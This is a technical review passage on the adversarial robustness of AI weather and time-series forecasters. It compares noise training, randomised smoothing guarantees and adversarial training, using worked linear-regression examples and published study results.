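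A follow-up study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), tested six AI models, including GenCast and versions of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Small errors grew quickly in only some of the models, and that growth came from numerical noise. For some models, it depended on whether the calculation ran on a CPU or a GPU. A noise test with very small perturbations may therefore measure the computer's rounding errors rather than the model's response to its input. Comparing unperturbed forecasts from both kinds of processor would reveal the problem.

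Models that produce their own ensembles do somewhat better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them and found that errors spread realistically from smaller to larger scales, but without the rapid early growth at small scales. The clearest case is NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based core with a neural network. At scales of about 400 km, its initial spread, measured by wind variance, was less than a tenth of that in ECMWF's ensemble, and it didn't catch up. The test is less informative for the other three models because their spread at that scale was already near its maximum at the first forecast step.

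The same paper describes how Bülte and others tested different kinds of noise in Pangu-Weather. Random fields that preserved the physical balance between wind and pressure gave better probabilistic forecasts than Gaussian noise or ECMWF's perturbations, though all three left the ensemble overconfident. Independent noise at each grid point may therefore be a weak baseline in weather models, even when it is the same size as the attack.

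### Too quiet and too sensitive

AI weather models respond too weakly to tiny random errors, yet small directed changes can produce false storms in one of them. Both can be true of the same model because tests with random errors measure its average response, while an attacker searches for its largest. Pangu-Weather's nearly proportional response could even help an attacker, since gradients are most reliable when a model is close to linear.

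The missing butterfly effect also inflates the adversarial-to-noise ratio. Suppose a directed change a thousand times smaller than today's errors moved the forecast equally far in Pangu-Weather and ICON. After three days, the noise baseline would be about 300 times larger in ICON, and the ratio would be smaller by the same factor. A large ratio in an AI model can therefore be partly due to the model underestimating the effect of noise in the real atmosphere. With errors of today's size, the two models differ by less than a factor of two.

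In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the weak response to the training data, which leave out the small, fast motions where errors first grow. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks with the same design and loss on data that varied in completeness. Tiny errors grew rapidly in the networks trained on nearly complete data, but mostly did not in those trained only on the slow variables. Training on the most complete data also made forecasts of the slow variables about seven times worse.

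Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its developers released separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Running the one-hour network continuously produced error growth similar to the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that leaving out small scales helps a model predict large weather patterns but makes it worse at representing the atmosphere's physics. They also warn that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a numerical one, because numerical models also have errors.

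### A flaw in the model or a property of the atmosphere

A house-price model that changes its estimate sharply after a tiny change in its inputs is probably wrong, but a weather model that does the same may be right, because small differences in the real atmosphere can send a typhoon to a different coast. The most direct way to check whether an AI weather model's sensitivity is realistic is to find a perturbation with that model and then add it to a physics-based model. If the perturbation grows in both, the real atmosphere is probably sensitive to it too, although the two models could share a mistake. If it grows only in the AI model, the most likely explanation is a flaw in that model.

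Chanthu's forecast passes this test, because the perturbation that moved the storm in FuXi moved it about as far in WRF, through meteorologically plausible changes to the surrounding winds. But the search made this result more likely by excluding small scales and surface variables and capping the perturbation at close to the size of the real analysis error. An attack without these restrictions could more easily exploit patterns that never occur in nature.

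The GenCast results are harder to classify. The attack raised forecast temperatures by an average of 24.6 °C within two days, even though the researchers chose the targets without regard to the weather that day. A small change in the atmosphere can sometimes send a typhoon along a different route, but it is hard to believe that one could produce a record heat wave in most large cities within two days, whatever the weather. This suggests that much of the sensitivity is a flaw in the model. Running the altered states through a physics-based model would test this more firmly, and the result might differ between a moved hurricane and an invented heat wave.

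Whether an attack exploits a true sensitivity or a flaw in the AI model also affects how a weather centre could defend itself. Imgrund and colleagues consider checking every extreme forecast against a physics-based model, but object that an attack hiding a storm would never trigger the check. The check could also fail if the attack exploits a true sensitivity, because the physics-based model would start from the same falsified data and could confirm the false forecast, as WRF did with the altered track of Chanthu. The check can catch attacks that depend on a flaw in the AI model, but against attacks that exploit a true sensitivity, the centre has to protect the observations.

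## Whether training with noise protects against directed changes

Random noise and adversarial perturbations are different problems, so a model trained to tolerate one may not tolerate the other. Nguyen and Raff's stability penalty uses random changes to make a model resist directed ones, so it relies on at least some protection carrying over. In linear regression we can calculate how much carries over, because both kinds of training have an exact formula.

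### Two penalties on the weights

Suppose a researcher adds fresh independent noise with variance σ² to every input during training and leaves the targets alone. As before, the noise adds $\sigma^2\|\beta\|_2^2$ to the expected squared error of each example. With $e_i$ for the clean error on example $i$, training on noisy inputs therefore minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i e_i^2+\sigma^2\|\beta\|_2^2$$

This is *ridge regression*, a standard method that shrinks a model's weights to prevent overfitting. Training on the worst-case inputs within a budget ε instead minimises

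$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(|e_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_q\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_i e_i^2+2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_q\,\frac1n\sum_i|e_i|+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_q^2$$

where $q$ is 2 for ℓ2 attacks and 1 for ℓ∞ attacks. Noise training has no equivalent of the middle term, and under ℓ∞ attacks the norm of the weights is different too.

Because of the different norm, the two kinds of training can prefer different models. Suppose one model gives four inputs a weight of 0.3 each, another gives the first input a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, and both are off by 1 on every example:

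| Squared error | Weights (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | Weights (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Random signs, ±0.5 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | 1.69 | 2.25 |
| ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.5 | 2.56 | 2.25 |

Noise training would select the first model and ℓ∞ adversarial training the second. If the clean errors differ, the middle term can reverse a ranking even under an ℓ2 budget. Suppose σ = ε = 1, and one model has an error of 1 and weights of length 1, while a more accurate model has an error of 0.2 and weights of length 1.5. Noise raises their squared errors to 2 and 2.29, which favors the less accurate model, but the attack raises them to 4 and 2.89, which favors the more accurate one.

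The ℓ1 norm also favours *sparse* models, in which many weights are exactly zero. If two inputs carry the same information, splitting a weight of 1 equally between them halves $\|\beta\|_2^2$ but leaves $\|\beta\|_1$ unchanged. Noise training therefore spreads the weight. Spreading it does not lower the penalty in ℓ∞ adversarial training, which drops an input that is slightly less useful. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) found this pattern in data on 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave sparse weights much like those from the lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm directly, while training against ℓ2 attacks gave weights similar to those from ridge regression.

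### A sudden switch

Even the ℓ2 version differs from ridge regression in how it responds to the budget. Take a single training example with input 1 and target 1, and a model with one weight $b$. Noise training minimises $(1-b)^2+\sigma^2b^2$, and adversarial training minimises $(|1-b|+\varepsilon|b|)^2$:

| σ or ε | Weight after noise training | Weight after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 |
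| 0.9 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |

Starting from a perfect fit, reducing $b$ by a small amount $s$ adds $s$ to the error and takes $\varepsilon s$ off the attacker's shift, so it helps only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1. Noise training always shrinks $b$ a little, because it squares the new error, which makes a small error negligible.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general version for models with more weights than training examples. For every budget below some threshold, adversarial training fits the training data exactly and picks the exact fit with the smallest norm. Ridge regression reaches this solution only in the limit as its penalty goes to zero. They put the threshold at the smallest nonzero entry in the data, which can't be right in general. Two nearly identical examples with very different targets require huge weights for an exact fit, and a model with all its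 weights at zero would have a smaller error under attack. In the diabetes data, the weights from ℓ2 adversarial training all dropped to zero at a budget of about 0.3, while the ridge weights shrank gradually.

### How much noise is enough

Noise training can still protect a linear model well against ℓ2 attacks if the noise is large enough. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that, for Gaussian data, ridge regression with a penalty of $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_2^2$ comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error under attack. Their formula for that error implies that the factor is at most 1.8.

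This penalty corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of ε in every input. With 96 inputs, such noise is about 9.8 times as long as the attack it protects against. Noise of the same length as the attack would give a penalty 96 times weaker, so matching the two lengths, which is right for a fair test, would add far too little noise for training. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the corresponding penalty is $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_1^2$, which independent noise can't produce at any strength.

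Training with noise makes the model somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, ridge regression divides every weight by $1+\varepsilon^2$. The model loses a share $\big(\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)\big)^2$ of the variance it could have explained, which is 0.01% for ε = 0.1, 4% for ε = 0.5 and 25% for ε = 1. Dohmatob and Scetbon call this level of loss the "free lunch" threshold, because a model that is allowed to lose this much accuracy can be about as robust as any linear model. A model that has to be more accurate may have to be less robust.

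### Noise-trained DeepAR under attack

Yoon and colleagues tested noise training on DeepAR, a recurrent network that predicts a probability distribution one step at a time. They multiplied every value in the training data by 1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They also tried *randomised smoothing*, which runs the trained network, unchanged, on many noisy copies of the input and pools the forecasts. The smoothing noise was usually much stronger, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

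The attack pushed one step of the forecast towards several false targets within a relative ℓ2 budget, and the researchers kept the worst result. The table gives the normalised deviation of the forecast for day 14 on M4-Daily, a collection of daily series, averaged over ten runs. The look-back window was 56 days, so a budget of 1 would allow every reading to change by about 13%.

| Defence | No attack | Budget 0.6 | Budget 1.0 | Budget 1.4 |
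|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 | 0.247 | 0.376 | 0.442 |
| Smoothing | 0.065 | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.392 |
| Noise training | 0.056 | 0.084 | 0.219 | 0.493 |
| Both | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.194 | 0.415 |

At a budget of 0.6, noise training cut the damage from 0.185 to 0.028, so robustness to random changes carried over to directed ones. At 1.4, the noise-trained network did worse than the ordinary one. Yoon and colleagues write that noise training tended to help at all attack sizes. That holds for most of their results, but not for this one or for the first hour of the traffic forecasts at the two largest budgets. One possible reason is that the training noise had a typical relative length of 0.1 × √56, or 0.75, so the network was rarely trained on inputs as far from the originals as those in the strongest attacks.

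Noise training also improved ordinary accuracy, which the researchers had not expected. Over the whole forecast, it reduced the clean error from 0.024 to 0.018 on exchange rates, from 0.131 to 0.127 on traffic and from 0.075 to 0.067 on electricity. Each gain is only about two standard errors. But noise training raised the error for the first day of the forecast from 0.008 to 0.013 on exchange rates and from 0.018 to 0.027 on M4-Daily.

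Ridge regression offers a partial explanation, because it penalises large weights, which can reduce overfitting. Bishop showed in 1995 that training with noise amounts to this kind of penalty more generally. But DeepAR's training values serve as both inputs and targets, so the targets were noisy too. In linear regression, independent noise on the targets only adds a constant to the expected loss and leaves the best weights unchanged. Yoon and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that noisy targets lead neural networks to solutions that generalise better, and say they know of no earlier study of the effect in forecasting.

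They also tested a single false reading at the end of the series, of the kind a misplaced decimal point might cause. A reading of twice the true value shifted the ordinary network's exchange-rate forecasts by 15.0% and the noise-trained network's by 3.6%. At ten times the true value, the shifts were 39% and 19%.

Smoothing alone helped much less than noise training at small and medium budgets, and it raised the clean error for the first hour of traffic from 0.146 to 0.196. On electricity data, where the smoothing noise was only 0.1, smoothing made almost no difference. This can happen because smoothing changes a forecaster only where its response is curved over the range of the noise. In a linear model, the noise averages out, so the smoothed forecast is identical to the original and equally vulnerable.

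### From random noise to a guarantee

The main attraction of smoothing is that it comes with a proof, and it needs no retraining, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) points out. The smoothed model is

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\eta)]$$

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input.

Suppose a solar farm can produce between 0 and 100 MW and its forecaster never predicts anything outside that range. The smoothed forecast is an average over a cloud of noisy inputs centred on the real readings. An attacker who moves the readings by a distance of 0.1σ moves the whole cloud by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap by 96%, so the attacker has replaced only 4% of the average. Even if the forecaster predicted 0 MW for everything the cloud left behind and 100 MW for everything it moved onto, the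 smoothed forecast would rise by only 4 MW. For outputs within a range of width $B$,

$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\le B\Big(2\Phi\Big(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. This holds for any forecaster, however erratic, and for every direction of attack.

The number of inputs, d, doesn't appear in the formula because only movement along the line between the two centres affects the overlap. The noise has a length of about σ√d. Smoothing therefore uses long random perturbations to guarantee protection against much shorter directed ones. The ratio of their lengths contains the same factor of √d as the gap between noise and attacks.

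A lemma that Yoon and colleagues use gives a tighter limit when the forecast is near either end of its range. If the smoothed forecast $g$ is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a perturbation $\delta$ can't change $\Phi^{-1}(g(x))$ by more than $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. A perturbation of length 0.1σ could therefore raise a forecast of 50 MW to 54 MW, but a forecast of 10 MW only to 11.9 MW. Classifiers get similar guarantees because the probability of a label also lies between 0 and 1. By the formula in *Position* (2025), no perturbation shorter than 1.28σ can change the smoothed classifier's answer if at least 90% of the noisy copies get one label and at most 10% get any other.

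### Outputs without a limit

Many regression models have no fixed output range, so the forecaster might return an enormous value in the small region that only the moved cloud of noisy copies covers. The shift would then have no guaranteed limit. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, obtain a limit by using the variance $C$ of the forecaster's outputs over the noisy copies.

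The attack changes the average by $\mathbb{E}[(f-g(x))(w-1)]$, where $w$ is the ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of $f$ times that of $w$, and the variance of $w$ is $e^{\|\delta\|_2^2/\sigma^2}-1$. The smoothed forecast therefore can't move by more than $t$ if the attack is shorter than

$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\log\Big(1+\frac{t^2}{C}\Big)}$$

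The load model that averages 96 readings shows how loose this is. With smoothing noise of 40 MW per reading, the standard deviation of its output is 4.1 MW:

| Allowed shift in the forecast | Attack length actually needed | Guaranteed length $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 MW | 20 MW | 19 MW |
| 10 MW | 98 MW | 56 MW |
| 20 MW | 196 MW | 72 MW |

The formula has to cover every function with the same variance, including one that grows exponentially in the direction of the attack. The averaging model doesn't grow that way, but its variance alone isn't enough to rule out such growth.

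Zhang and Frank therefore add the length $G$ of the smoothed model's gradient, which gives a largest shift of

$$\sqrt{C-\sigma^2G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}+RG$$

For a linear model, $C$ equals $\sigma^2G^2$, so the first term is zero and the bound is exact. The guarantee for a 10 MW shift rises from 56 to 98 MW. Using the gradient doesn't always raise the guarantee this much. If the averaging model also had a curved response that doubled its output variance, both formulas would give a guarantee of about 47 MW.

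Earlier methods for regression, RS-Reg and α-smoothing, estimate how often the noisy outputs fall within an acceptable region. Zhang and Frank object that this ignores how far outside the region an output falls. The earlier guarantees also compare the smoothed forecast under attack with the base model's clean output, although the user sees only the smoothed forecast. Zhang and Frank report that their gradient version gave much larger guaranteed distances than α-smoothing in a test predicting the rotation of handwritten digits.

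Another solution is to use the median of the noisy outputs instead of the mean, as *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes. The probability that an output falls below a given value lies between 0 and 1, so the earlier lemma applies even if the outputs are unbounded. After an attack of length 0.5σ, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy outputs. These bounds are also exact for a linear model.

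Yoon and colleagues apply the lemma in the same way to probabilistic forecasts, bounding how fast the smoothed distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, as a very small attack grows. If that distribution is a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the bound is $s/\sigma$. With $s$ = 100 MW and $\sigma$ = 40 MW, each megawatt of attack length could move the forecast by up to 2.5 MW. The bound would be just as high for a forecaster that ignored its input and always predicted the same distribution, because $s$ includes uncertainty that has nothing to do with the input. Their guarantee for larger attacks is looser still, because its constant contains the average length of the noise, roughly $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, as if every random draw pointed along the attack.

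All these guarantees depend on quantities that the user has to estimate by running the model many times. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this computing time the main weakness of smoothing, since fewer runs mean either less confidence or more failures to certify a robust prediction. Estimation is harder when the model's outputs have no limit. If a forecasting model returned a million megawatts for one noisy input in a million, that input would dominate the variance, and 1,000 runs would miss it 99.9% of the time.

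### Training on attacks

Protection against directed changes also gives some protection against noise. If no perturbation within a budget can move a forecast by more than 10 MW, then no random perturbation within that budget can either. But adversarial training can still favor a model that does worse under noise. In the four-input example, training against ℓ∞ attacks would select the model with the larger error under random signs.

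In the wind-power experiment of Heinrich and colleagues, adversarial training roughly halved the damage that noise did to the LSTM, so some of the robustness carried over to noise. However, it also raised the errors of the LSTM and the CNN on clean data, and the ordinary versions of both were still more accurate under noise.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* applies adversarial training to a forecaster called Spacetime, which reads 84 hours of one customer's electricity use and predicts the next 12. Before adversarial training, its forecasts were off by 6.5% on average. The study limits attacks by detection instead of by a norm, so the search for an attack stops when it would set off an alarm. The researchers train the forecaster first on clean data, then on attacked inputs with the true targets. This reduced the mean absolute error under attack by at most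 10%, far less than the improvement in the wind-power CNN. The training attacks may also have been too weak, since attacks built from data alone, without gradients, could do at least 33% more damage in the same study than PGD with a small step size.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) continued training a classifier on PGD examples, which raised its accuracy under attack by 4.7% to 18.6%, depending on the budget, and its clean accuracy by 0.4%. The researchers suggest that the attacked examples helped by adding to scarce training data. If so, the benefit would be the same kind that DeepAR got from random noise, and it wouldn't depend on the direction of the changes. Continuing to train the same classifier on random changes of equal size instead would show whether the benefit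 required the attack.
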